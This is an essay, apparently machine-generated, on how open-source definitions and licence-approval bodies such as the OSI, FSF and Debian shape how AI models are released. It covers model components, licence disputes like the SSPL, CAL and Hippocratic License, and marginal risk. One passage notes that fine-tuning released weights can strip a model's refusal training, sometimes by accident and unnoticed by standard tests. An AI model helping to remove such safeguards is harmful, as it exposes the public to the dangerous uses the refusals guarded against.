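# How Definitions of Open-Source AI Shape the Way Models Are Released, and the Risks That Follow

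## What does an "open" AI model include, and who decides what the word means?

An open AI model is one whose developer has published at least some of what went into it, so that other people can run it on their own machines, change it or study it. People disagree about how much a developer has to publish for a model to count as open. Many companies call a model open if anyone can download it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, asks for much more. People use even the narrower terms loosely. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, many call any model they can host themselves "open weight", whatever its licence. In June 2026 the technology ministers of the G7 countries published a framework that called for shared language on the subject.

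### The parts of a release

The central part of a model is its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. The other components are the code, data and documentation used to produce or explain the weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024), a scheme for classifying releases, lists 17 separate components, but six broader parts are enough for most arguments about openness.

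| Part of the release | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the model, run it, train it further |
| Architecture and inference code | Load the weights and get output from them; without this part the weights are a long list of numbers |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model, and repeat the procedure on other data |
| Training data | Look for errors, bias, private records or dangerous material; rebuild the model with some of it removed |
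| Documentation (technical report, test results, descriptions of the model and its data) | Learn what the model is for and how well it performed |
| Licence | Know which of these things the developer permits |

The licence is the least settled part. Developers who attach one usually borrow a software licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. But White and colleagues argue that weights are data, not code, so a software licence covers the architecture but leaves the legal position of the weights untested. The OSI takes no view on whether copyright applies to weights. White and colleagues also cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them, had no licence.

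### What the weights allow on their own

Suppose a hospital downloads a model to summarise its doctors' notes. It gets the weights, the architecture and a little code to run them, which is what most developers publish. The hospital can now run the model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps a few thousand old notes with good summaries. Starting from the published weights, software gives the model a note, measures how much its summary differs from the good one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. The developer has already done the expensive work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds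 of millions of dollars.

Suppose the model keeps getting one drug's dose wrong. The hospital can try to fine-tune the error away. Without the training data, however, it cannot find out whether the error came from a bad document, how many other errors came from the same source, or whether the data included the tests on which the model scored well. It also cannot build a new version with the bad documents removed, because that would require both the data and the training code.

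Researchers who have all of a model's parts can run experiments that are impossible with the weights alone. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and then watched the model memorise and forget them.

Fine-tuning can also be used to remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else, so further training can undo it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

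### The four freedoms

The demand for more than weights comes from an older argument about software. The Free Software Foundation, the organisation that Richard Stallman founded to campaign for users' control over their programs, holds that a program is free (as in speech, not price) if its users have four freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, which is the Foundation's official text, numbers them from zero:

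- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0)
- to study how it works and change it (freedom 1)
- to redistribute copies (freedom 2)
- to distribute copies of their changed versions (freedom 3)

The OSI's definition of open-source AI similarly requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. They can use it for "any purpose", including one the developer dislikes.

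Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to a program's source code, which the GNU Project defines as the preferred form of the program for making changes. A model has no obvious equivalent. If changing a model means fine-tuning it, the weights look like the preferred form, and the hospital already has what it needs. But if it means being able to remove a document from the training data and retrain, the weights are closer to the finished program that a software company ships without its source. Much of the dispute over the word "open" is about which of these descriptions is right. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), published in October 2024, requires the weights, the code and either the training data or a detailed account of it.

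### Closed, open-weight, use-restricted and fully open

A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's computers, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer sees the requests and can refuse them or cut a user off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Trinity-Large, from the US company Arcee AI, is a current example. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* announces that the whole Trinity family is moving to a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation wrote for models.

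A use-restricted release makes the weights easy to download, but its licence forbids certain uses. Meta's Llama 4, from 2025, is an example; the terms for Llama models prohibit military use, among other things. A fully open release includes the weights, data and code, with no restrictions on use. Olmo is the standard example.

Real releases do not always fit into one of these categories. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, come with much of their training data but not all of it (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*, lecture at Harvard). Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight but releases it under a licence named after the model, so users have to read the terms to learn what they permit.

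"Open" is hard to define partly because it has to describe both how much the developer published and what the recipient may do with it. For example, the BigScience research collaboration released the weights, data and code for its multilingual model BLOOM, but under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), one of a family of licences that restrict the use of a model and everything derived from it. Bengio and colleagues place BLOOM one step short of fully open and much more open than Llama 4. White and colleagues do not count it as open, because they treat openness as a yes-or-no property of the licence, as it always was for software. They grade "completeness" separately, in three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, final weights and documentation, the middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the top class adds the datasets and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved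 partway through training). A restrictive licence on any component required for the lowest class disqualifies the whole release.

This division seems more useful because it stops a developer from making up for a restrictive licence with extra files, or for missing files with a permissive licence. It also makes clear how open-weight differs from open source, since an open-weight release can have a free licence and still be too incomplete to count as open source. This is the usual situation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the account of training data that the OSI asks for. When a developer calls such a model open source, critics call it openwashing.

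### Who decides

No one owns the term "open source". The OSI tried to register it as a trademark and failed, so a court would not enforce the OSI's rules against a company that misuses it. The influence of the OSI and a few similar organisations comes from developers and corporate lawyers, who habitually treat their approval as the test of whether something is open source.

The Free Software Foundation published its definition of free software in 1986 and keeps a list of licences that satisfy it. Debian, a volunteer project that builds an operating system from free software, wrote guidelines in 1997 for which programs to admit. The OSI turned them into its Open Source Definition the following year. The OSI judges licences against that definition and publishes the ones it approves.

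The Linux Foundation, an industry-backed non-profit that hosts the Linux kernel and many other shared projects, has a different role. It writes tools for openness, namely the framework of White and colleagues, several of whom work at the Foundation or in its AI groups, and OpenMDW, the licence that Arcee adopted. According to the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA has also adopted OpenMDW for Nemotron and other model families. On 13 August 2026, the Foundation submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the OSI for approval, in a message from Dolan (2026), *For Approval*. With NVIDIA behind it, the licence hardly needs the OSI's approval to spread, but the Foundation evidently thought that approval was worth having.

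The authority of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) covers only the legal text, however. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* states that the OSI will not review individual AI systems, just as it does not review programs. Volunteers checked about a dozen models while the OSI was preparing its Open Source AI Definition. Olmo passed, Llama 2 failed, and the volunteers thought BLOOM would probably pass if BigScience changed the licence, but the OSI describes these results as a learning exercise, not certification. A developer who wrongly calls a new model "open source" therefore faces criticism but no formal ruling from the OSI.

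### Why nobody can take weights back

A model's weights are computer files, and once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot find or delete the copies. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual misusers, but a determined one needs only a copy that somebody kept or posted elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw on its own servers, and every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but users have to choose to switch, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason not to.

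The law adds little to a developer's control over a released model. Under the Free Software Foundation's definition, the four freedoms must be permanent, so a licence that the developer can revoke at will is not a free licence. A restrictive licence does give the developer a legal claim, but the value of that claim depends on the chance of enforcing it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Llama models despite Meta's explicit prohibition.

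A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but cannot recall them once they are public. This is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer first gives vetted testers access, then perhaps offers the model through a hosted service, and publishes the weights last, if at all.

### Marginal risk and hazardous releases

None of this shows that a given release does harm. Most models cannot do much damage in anybody's hands, and a criminal may have other tools that work as well. The usual way to take account of this is marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In symbols, if $R$ is the expected harm,

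$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{with the release}) - R(\text{without it}).$$

If a model explains how to pick a lock, and the same explanation is in every library, the difference is close to zero.

The definition is simple, but the second term is hard to pin down because it depends on what one thinks people could already do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Closed models of similar ability were already on sale, so Kimi may have added little for people whose requests those models would accept. But closed providers can watch for misuse and block it, and for someone they would block, the first downloadable model of a given ability may be the first useful one. For that person,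 the right comparison is with older open-weight models, and the improvement over those is larger.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point, each increase might look acceptable on its own, but the total is five points, which nobody would have agreed to all at once.

Marginal risk compares a world with the model to a world without it. But a developer can usually release the same model in several ways, so judging the developer's conduct, or a definition's influence on it, requires comparing those options. Here, a release practice is hazardous if it raises the chance of serious harm compared with the other options, which include offering a hosted service, staging the release, publishing the weights without the training data, and publishing everything.

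Moonshot made such a choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported on 23 October that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the weights' arrival on Hugging Face on 5 November. Releasing the weights without the cut would have been more hazardous if the cut reduced what the model can do for an attacker, but only measurement can establish whether it did.

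The two comparisons can give different results. A weak model may be harmless however its developer releases it, in which case no release practice is hazardous, while a very capable one may carry high marginal risk even when released as carefully as possible. A hazardous practice may still be justified, since the benefits to people like the hospital's doctors may be worth some added risk. Whether a practice is hazardous also doesn't depend on whether the model qualifies as open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition has no safety test, and the organization treats responsible development as a separate issue, so a developer can meet every requirement with a model whose weights should not have been released.

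## How did licence-approval bodies come to set the norms of software release?

The rules that these bodies apply to software go back to three short texts from 1986, 1997 and 1998. Stallman published the earliest in the Free Software Foundation's newsletter, *GNU's Bulletin* (1986). That text listed only two freedoms: to copy a program and give it to one's neighbours, and to change it, which requires the source code. According to Wikipedia's *The Free Software Definition*, the Foundation added the freedom to study a program in 1996. The freedom to run a program for any purpose, now freedom 0, came later still.

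These freedoms describe what users should have, but it is not easy to check a particular licence against them. Debian's volunteers had to check licences constantly, because they were building an operating system out of other people's programs, and all sorts of licences were described as free. Bruce Perens, who led Debian at the time, drafted guidelines, which the other developers revised by email during June 1997. The project adopted them on 5 July as part of its "social contract". In it, Debian (1997) promised never to make the system depend on a non-free program. Debian's servers could still hold such programs in a separate area, but the programs were not part of Debian.

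Debian's guidelines, a volunteer project's rules for admitting software, influenced a large company's licence before the OSI existed. When Netscape decided to make its web browser free software, it asked the programmer and essayist Eric Raymond to advise on the licence. Perens (1999), in *The Open Source Definition*, recalls that Raymond insisted the licence comply with the guidelines, because otherwise nobody would take the browser seriously as free software.

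Raymond also thought that Stallman's talk of freedom put off business people, and wanted a name they would like better. At a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, Christine Peterson suggested "open source". Perens removed the references to Debian from the guidelines and called the result the Open Source Definition (OSD). Later that month, Raymond and Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI). According to its own history (Open Source Initiative, 2006), the OSI published its first formal list of approved licences in October 1999.

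### The ten criteria

Despite its name, the OSD is mostly a definition of acceptable licences. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives a rationale for every criterion. In summary, they are:

1. Anyone may sell or give away the software as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty.
2. The program comes with its source code, in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes.
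3. Anyone may modify the program and distribute the result under the same terms.
4. The licence may protect the author's reputation, for example by making people rename modified versions, but it has to let them distribute working copies of those versions.
5. The licence may not discriminate against any person or group.
6. The licence may not keep the program out of any field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research.
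7. Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights automatically, without signing anything further.
8. Those rights do not depend on the program staying in the collection it came with.
9. The licence may not restrict other software that happens to travel with the program, for example by demanding that everything on the same disc be open source.
10. The licence may not depend on a particular technology, such as a button that users click to agree.

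The first nine criteria of the OSI's Open Source Definition are Debian's, with small changes. Debian's tenth guideline only names three licences that Debian considers free, and the OSI added its own tenth criterion in 2004. Criteria 1, 8 and 9 reflect their Debian origin because they address the concerns of a distributor that packages thousands of programs together. Criterion 6 rules out restrictions on use.

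Only the second of the Open Source Definition's ten criteria concerns what the developer has to hand over, while the rest are about permission. This caused little trouble for software, because everyone knew roughly what source code was and the OSI could spend its time on the legal text.

### How the OSI approves a licence

A licence reaches the Open Source Initiative (OSI) list through an email discussion. *The License Review process* (2006), which the OSI last revised in March 2024, sets out the steps.

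The submitter first sends the licence's full text to license-review, a public mailing list that anyone can join. They must state that the licence meets the Open Source Definition, and specifically criteria 3, 5, 6 and 9, which the Open Source Initiative's *How the OSI checks if new licenses comply* says have caused the most problems. For a new licence, they must also say what gap it fills, compare it with the most similar approved licence and describe any legal review. Older licences face a lighter test if more than twenty unrelated projects have used them for at least five years.

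Then people on the list comment. The submitter can ignore suggestions, but if they ignore questions, the licence will probably not be approved. The text cannot change during the review, so to fix something the submitter has to withdraw the licence and send a new version. The OSI aims to decide within 60 days of the original submission or 30 days of a revision, whichever is later, and it can extend either period.

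A committee of the OSI's board follows the discussion and judges whether it has produced a consensus. If it has, the committee's chair recommends approval or rejection to the board and copies the mailing list. The board then votes, and the chair reports the result. If the licence is approved, the OSI adds it to its website.

Reviewers have much more discretion than checking a licence against the OSD's ten rules would allow. New licences must also meet standards that are not in the OSD. For example, it must be possible to comply with the licence, and it must not put the licensor in a structurally better position than everyone else. The list's consensus that a licence fails to protect software freedom can be enough to reject it, even if nobody can identify the criterion it breaks. Approving one licence also does not commit the OSI to approving another with similar terms.

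The outcome therefore depends heavily on who takes part in the mailing-list discussions. In the Open Source Initiative's *OSI License Discuss and Review*, the board admitted that the lists did not seem to represent all points of view on licensing, so it created the committee and appointed more moderators.

### MongoDB's Server Side Public License

On 16 October 2018 Eliot Horowitz, a co-founder of the database company MongoDB, submitted the Server Side Public License (SSPL) for approval. His message soon reached Debian too, in a post called *MongoDB Server Side Public License, Version 1 (SSPL v1)* (2018). MongoDB complained about cloud companies that rented out its database as a hosted service. Its chief executive, Dev Ittycheria, told The Register (2019) that these companies were content to capture all the value and give nothing back.

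The SSPL is an extreme form of copyleft. A copyleft licence lets anyone change and share a program, provided that they share their version, with its source code, on the same terms. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known example, this duty begins when someone distributes a copy. A cloud company can run the program on its own servers without distributing a copy, so the duty doesn't apply. The Affero version (AGPL), which MongoDB had used until then, extends the duty to anyone who lets people use a modified version over a network. The SSPL went further by requiring anyone who offered the program itself as a service to publish the source code of everything they used to provide that service, including the software for monitoring, backup and user interfaces, so that a customer could set up the same service independently.

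MongoDB argued, in the *Approval* thread on the OSI's list, that the SSPL only brought copyleft up to date. It said that programmers used to combine programs by linking them into one but now connect them over networks, so a copyleft that depends on linking misses most of the combinations that matter. Critics answered that the licence broke criterion 9 of the Open Source Definition by placing conditions on other people's software. They also said that nobody could comply with it, because a typical service includes proprietary components and open-source components whose licences do not allow a switch to the SSPL.

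Horowitz revised the text in November 2018 to exempt system libraries and major components such as the operating system's kernel. The revision also let providers use another approved licence for software they had no right to put under the SSPL. In February 2019 Horowitz proposed limiting the duty to publish to services that did much the same job as the program or got most of their value from it, so a shop keeping its orders in MongoDB would not have to publish anything. Opposition continued. According to the Open Source Initiative's *January 2019 License-Review Summary* (2019), Perens had already recommended rejection, arguing that supporters kept explaining why such a licence was necessary without resolving its conflicts with open-source principles.

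Horowitz (2019) withdrew the SSPL on 9 March in *Approval*. MongoDB still believed that the licence met the OSD, but accepted that it lacked the necessary consensus. The company would keep using the licence and would change its website to make clear that the OSI had not approved it.

The OSI's board therefore never voted on the SSPL, although people often say the OSI rejected it. Some participants thought the licence had not had a fair hearing. Berkus (2019), in *Approval*, disliked how MongoDB had introduced the licence but called the review a "dramatic failure", an endurance race of personal attacks on the company, won by the licensing enthusiasts with the most free time.

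The OSI has since given two reasons against the SSPL. Its review guidelines use the SSPL as their example of a licence that nobody could currently comply with. In January 2021, when the search-software company Elastic adopted the licence, the OSI's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* appealed to criterion 6 instead, pointing out that Elastic had boasted of being able to stop cloud providers from offering its software as a service. The compliance argument seems stronger, because the SSPL does not literally forbid hosting but attaches a condition to it, as other copyleft licences do. A condition that nobody can meet has the same effect as a ban, whatever its author intended. But this argument works best against version 1, since the later drafts were meant to make compliance possible.

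Luis Villa, a former OSI board member, observed in Sonar's *What I learned from the Server Side Public License* that nobody seemed to have adopted those drafts, not even MongoDB. Villa had originally defended MongoDB against the charge that its licence was suspect because a company had written it, but partly recanted after Elastic's switch. Villa came to think the OSI should consider more than the text of a new licence, including how seriously its author tries to explain it to developers and lawyers. Another consideration was dual licensing, where a company offers a program under a demanding licence and sells exemptions to customers who cannot accept it. Such a company profits when its licence frightens people, so it has little reason to make the terms clearer. Villa suggested that the OSI ask whether any independent project wants to use a new licence. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell doubted this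 proposal in *Where are the Goalposts* (2021), taking it to mean that the OSI would judge movements instead of licences.

### The Cryptographic Autonomy License

On 22 April 2019, six weeks after MongoDB's withdrawal, the lawyer Van Lindberg submitted a licence that also extended copyleft. Under the Cryptographic Autonomy License (CAL), anyone who provides a service with the software has to give its users their own data as well as the source code. Suppose someone keeps ten years of notes on a website that runs on CAL software. With the source code alone, they could set up an identical but empty website. The CAL also entitles them to their notes, so they can leave the original site without losing them.

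The committee recommended against the first draft. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Rationale Cryptographic Autonomy License*, the draft conflicted with criteria 5 and 6 because a special provision for people subject to the European Union's data protection law favoured one group over others. The draft also used the term "public performance", which comes from US copyright law and which courts elsewhere might read quite differently. The committee's members disagreed on the main question, whether an open-source licence could require people to hand over data at all, and they asked for more public discussion.

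The review of the later versions of the Cryptographic Autonomy License took five months and more than 350 emails. Meeker (2020), in *Cryptographic Autonomy License Approved by OSI*, describes the central dispute as whether the data requirement was a restriction on use, which criterion 6 forbids, or a condition that preserves users' freedom. The GPL's third version already had a condition of the second kind, which requires a company that sells a device containing GPL software to supply whatever information a buyer needs to install a modified version.

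The committee accepted the comparison after asking Lindberg to define the data more narrowly. The final text covers only data that belongs to the user, or that the user has some right to, and that they need to use their own copy of the software in substantially the same way. The board approved it on 14 February 2020 by eight votes to none, with one abstention and two members absent, as the committee's chair reported in Chestek (2020), *For approval*.

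Perens, who co-wrote the OSD, had left the OSI by then. Slashdot's *Open Source Initiative Co-Founder Bruce Perens Resigns* reproduces a statement in which Perens wrote that the OSI was "enthusiastically headed toward accepting a license that isn't freedom respecting". Perens could not stop the organisation from interpreting the definition differently, but very few people took part in interpreting it. When someone called for a straw poll on the list that February, four people replied, three in favour and one asking for more discussion.

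The OSI's committee conceded that companies could exploit Lindberg's CAL for dual licensing, one of the main suspicions about MongoDB's SSPL, but decided that the risk was tolerable. Differences between the two cases may explain this leniency. Giving users a copy of their own data is feasible, while relicensing an entire cloud service mostly isn't. Lindberg also presented the CAL as a beta and rewrote it until the committee was satisfied, whereas MongoDB had already released its database under the SSPL when the review began.

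The case also set a precedent, although the OSI does not consider itself bound by precedents. The committee accepted that a software licence could require someone to hand over data if the software was of little use without that data. The same argument came up again over AI models and their training data.

### What a refusal costs

The founders had wanted legal backing for the term "open source", and in 1998 Perens applied to register it as a certification mark, a trademark that its owner lets others use on products that meet a standard. The application lapsed. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (2007), Raymond explained in June 1999 that the US trademark office would almost certainly find the phrase too descriptive to register, and that the OSI would have to rely on "market pressure" instead. The OSI offered a substitute mark, "OSI Certified". Mitchell notes in *Open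 Source Property* (2020) that the OSI's registrations cover "open source" only as part of longer names.

The most concrete form of market pressure is admission to an operating system such as Debian, which makes a program easy to install and keeps it supplied with security fixes. Debian removed MongoDB from its development version in February 2020 but still had an old release in its long-term support editions. Sylvain (2020), in *MongoDB license change and security support*, explained that MongoDB was now publishing its fixes under the SSPL, so copying them into the old release would break both Debian's rules and MongoDB's licence, and that the code was too complex for volunteers to write their own. Sylvain proposed dropping support. Tille (2026), in *wiredtiger for Debian*, notes that Debian still ships an old version of MongoDB's storage engine because the newer ones date from after MongoDB's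 move to the SSPL.

One project's decision can spread to others that never examine the licence. When developers of PureOS, a system based on Debian, discussed MongoDB, Lamb (2019), in *Fedora removes MongoDB due to Server Side License issues*, said they should just follow Debian and saw no need for a policy of their own. Approval lists probably have power mainly because reading licences is tedious and requires expertise, so most people are glad to let someone else do it.

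Fedora, the Linux system that Red Hat sponsors, made its own decision to bar software under the SSPL. Its licensing expert, Tom Callaway, announced the ban and wrote that the licence was designed to discriminate against a particular class of users. DevClass' *Red Hat/Fedora decide MongoDB’s SSLP doesn’t fit* reported that Red Hat had also left MongoDB out of its commercial system, RHEL 8.0. Packt Hub's *After Red Hat, Homebrew removes MongoDB from core formulas* reported that Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had removed MongoDB too, and that Red Hat had moved its Satellite product to a rival database, PostgreSQL. The licence may not have been decisive for Satellite, because its developers said that PostgreSQL suited the product better.

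Fedora made its decision in January 2019, about two months before MongoDB withdrew the SSPL from review, so the OSI's process cannot have caused it. Fedora applied similar principles to the same text and reached the same conclusion. The shared norm seems to have mattered more than the OSI's procedure, at least here.

Not everyone shares the norm. When Arch Linux developers discussed MongoDB in the same week, Linderud (2019) said in *Mongodb and SSPL* that they did not care whether the licence was free or met the OSI's standard, only whether they could legally redistribute the program.

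Inside organisations, the pressure comes from lawyers. Many employers let staff use software under familiar licences but require a review of anything else. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used MongoDB in two internal tools. After Debian's decision, an engineer listed the options on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker, and noted that taking SSPL packages directly from MongoDB would require legal approval. Even without a ban, an engineer who can choose between databases may well prefer one that doesn't need approval.

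Websites that host code can also steer developers towards approved licences. GitHub offers a menu of licences to anyone starting a project, and the OSI has approved the best-known ones, including MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL. These were popular before GitHub existed, so it is hard to say how much the menu adds. This influence looks weaker for AI models. Hugging Face lets developers label a model with a Responsible AI Licence or one of Meta's Llama licences as easily as with an approved one, and many choose no licence at all.

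There is little evidence on public procurement. The OSI's history says that governments and standards bodies refer to its list of approved licences, but does not name any of them. A technology paper from the US town of Chapel Hill reproduces *The Open Source Definition*, which suggests that officials there found the definition useful, but not that they bought only software that met it.

Reputation can be powerful when a developer needs the community's goodwill. In the late 1990s, a group called KDE was building a free desktop for Linux on top of Qt, a library of graphical components from the company Troll Tech. Qt was free for some uses on Linux, but its licence prohibited modification, and other uses required a $1,500 developer's licence. Perens and others argued that KDE could not call itself open source while it depended on Qt. One group of programmers started a rival desktop, GNOME, and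 another began writing a free replacement for Qt. Troll Tech then switched to an open-source licence, and let Perens check the text before announcing it. Perens, who is not a neutral source, presents this as a triumph for the OSD. But even by this account, criticism alone did not move Troll Tech, which gave way when GNOME was winning praise and the replacement for Qt was nearly usable.

Elastic had less to fear from the OSI. In the January 2021 statement, the OSI's board called the SSPL a "fauxpen" licence and said that companies were being deceptive if they described software under it as open source, but it accepted that a proprietary licence might suit some businesses. Mitchell (2021), in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*, thought that the OSI's criticism of Elastic had failed. The OSI has also asked organisations to sign a public statement reaffirming support for its definition, which WP Tavern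 describes in *Open Source Initiative Calls Organizations to Reaffirm Support for Its Definition*.

The critics of the SSPL have largely won the argument over the use of the word. MongoDB agreed to correct its website, and when a reader of the Linux news site LWN still defended the licence in September 2025, the site's editor, corbet (2025), replied in *SSPL is a free license* that the community clearly considered it non-free and that anyone who disagreed was welcome to use it. The critics had less success against the licence itself. Troll Tech had needed Linux programmers, who were about to have an alternative, but MongoDB and Elastic wanted protection from cloud companies, and any licence that the OSI would approve had to let those companies host the software without paying.

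## Why do these bodies reject licences that forbid harmful uses?

MongoDB wrote its licence to protect its income, but other developers have written licences to keep their work away from torturers, border police or weapons makers. These bodies reject those licences too. The Open Source Definition and the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms both require that anyone be allowed to use a program for any purpose, so a licence that forbids even one purpose does not qualify. Defenders of this rule add that use restrictions are hard to interpret, conflict with one another and do little to stop wrongdoers. If they are wrong about that last point, the rule allows some harm that use restrictions could have prevented.

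### Criteria 5 and 6, and freedom 0

Criterion 5 of the Open Source Definition (OSD) forbids a licence to discriminate against "any person or group of persons". Criterion 6 forbids it to stop anyone from using the program in "a specific field of endeavor". Both rules come from Debian's guidelines, and Perens wrote them with the licence for SPICE, a program that simulates electronic circuits, in mind. The University of California had released SPICE under terms that barred the South African police from using it. By the time Perens came across the licence, apartheid was over and the force had black officers, but the ban still applied. Perens adds in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work* that the police never had any use for a circuit simulator. Debian put SPICE in its non-free area. Perens pointed out in 1999 that people who had built on the program had to keep the ban in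 their own versions.

In its notes on the definition, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) says that criterion 5 is meant to let the widest range of people contribute, and that criterion 6 mainly targets licences that shut out businesses. Neither note discusses harm, but the OSI applies the criteria to harmful uses. When developers ask whether they can stop evil people from using their program, it replies that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". It does not even let a licence require users to obey US export controls, though the licence may warn that they exist.

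The Free Software Foundation's freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, also rules out licences that forbid harmful uses. It limits only what the developer can forbid. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman explains that fraud committed with a free program is still fraud, whatever the licence permits.

### The case against use restrictions

Stallman mainly objects to the power that a use restriction gives the developer. Someone can use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, but few people would want pen makers to decide what their customers may write. A developer who can forbid torture can also forbid uses that many people consider legitimate. The animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence against causing pain to any animal with a backbone, which would have ruled out much medical research.

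A licence that its author raised on the OSI's discussion list in 2024 banned any use that significantly harmed the environment, "as determined at the discretion of the Organization" (quoted in Mihai, 2024, *License-discuss Digest, Vol 133, Issue 3*). The organisation could therefore find a user in breach even if they had obeyed every environmental law.

Restrictions also accumulate. An operating system combines hundreds of programs, and if many of them had their own banned uses, users would have to check them all before starting any task. Stallman imagines one program that may not process meat, another that may not process pork, and a third that may process any vegetable except spinach. He thinks most people would give up and buy a proprietary system. Some programs could not be combined at all. The GPL forbids adding restrictions beyond its own, so a programmer cannot merge GPL code with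 code whose licence bans certain uses.

Another objection is that the wording of these bans can be subjective. Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) argues that people disagree about what is evil, and that both their views and the meanings of words change, so a subjective ban may come to mean something its author never intended. It is less clear that vagueness makes a ban unenforceable, an idea that Mitchell's *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (2023) challenges. If Mitchell is right, a vague ban still has legal force, but it will mostly worry careful users who read the licence.

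Finally, Stallman argues that licences cannot stop the worst offenders. Developers enforce licences through the courts, and a state that tortures people will not let its courts stop it over a software licence. He notes that US courts have dismissed torture victims' lawsuits on grounds of national security, so a programmer's copyright claim would hardly do better. A blog post on liw.fi makes the same point about murderers and very rich companies. It adds that honest people try to follow the rules, so an awkward licence may stop them from building something useful.

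A standard text could fix some of the vagueness and incompatibility, but the objection to developers' power would apply even to a perfectly clear ban that worked. Stallman does leave developers one form of control. They can decide what the program can do, so they don't have to write features they disapprove of. Moonshot made this kind of choice when it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it could do without a licence term or a court.

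### The Hippocratic License

Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer known for a widely used code of conduct, published the Hippocratic License in September 2019. According to It's FOSS's *The Great Open Source Divide*, it added conditions to the MIT licence and grew out of protests against technology companies that worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The first version banned uses that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of underprivileged people.

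The OSI soon asked Ehmke to change wording that could make people think the licence was open source. Ehmke replied, in a post reproduced by It's FOSS, that open source was at fault because it stopped programmers from protecting their labour from organisations like ICE. Ehmke also called the OSD "horribly dated" (Boing Boing, 2019).

Supporters of licences that forbid harmful uses point out that open-source licences already set conditions, for example on how people may share modified versions. *I don't want my software to kill people* argues that an author who gives work away should be able to add another condition rather than accept that someone may use the work to kill.

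Perens sympathised with Ehmke's aim but thought the text contradicted itself. A war to free an oppressed people harms the losing side, whose members may then count as underprivileged. Ordinary competition harms people too, since a good free program can ruin a company that sells a similar one. Perens also doubted that a court would enforce the ban, because copyright covers acts like copying and adapting a work, not hurting someone.

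Ehmke's later drafts were more precise. One version, quoted in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses* (VanL, 2020), banned uses that break laws protecting human, civil, labour and other rights. Ehmke told the OSI's discussion list that the licence relied on standards that the world's nations had agreed, not on anyone's personal beliefs. *Ethical open source licensing* (Weimer, 2020) quotes this argument, along with Ehmke's claim that the licence discriminated against no group or field. The licence's own website, *The Hippocratic License*, explains this claim by saying that soldiers and police officers may use the software in their work like anyone else, and that the licence forbids certain activities for everyone.

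This reading of criterion 6 is reasonable for torture, which few people would call a field of endeavour. But a field can easily be described as an activity. A ban on "altering genes" would exclude genetic research, the OSD's own example, without naming the field. The website concedes that on a strict, "traditionalist" reading the licence may deliberately violate both criteria.

A licence that bans only what is already illegal adds little, except that the developer can also sue. Ehmke's supporters would answer that this is worth having when governments do not enforce their own laws. If the ban goes further than existing law, the developer is making rules for other people, and Stallman's objection applies in full.

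### How a Responsible AI Licence works

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which date from 2018, apply the same idea to models. They are meant to give researchers without lawyers a ready-made option between publishing a model with no restrictions and keeping it private. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with four developers, all of whom had felt a tension between openness and worry about misuse. All four had already adopted such a licence, so the interviews cannot show how many teams would have kept their models private without one.

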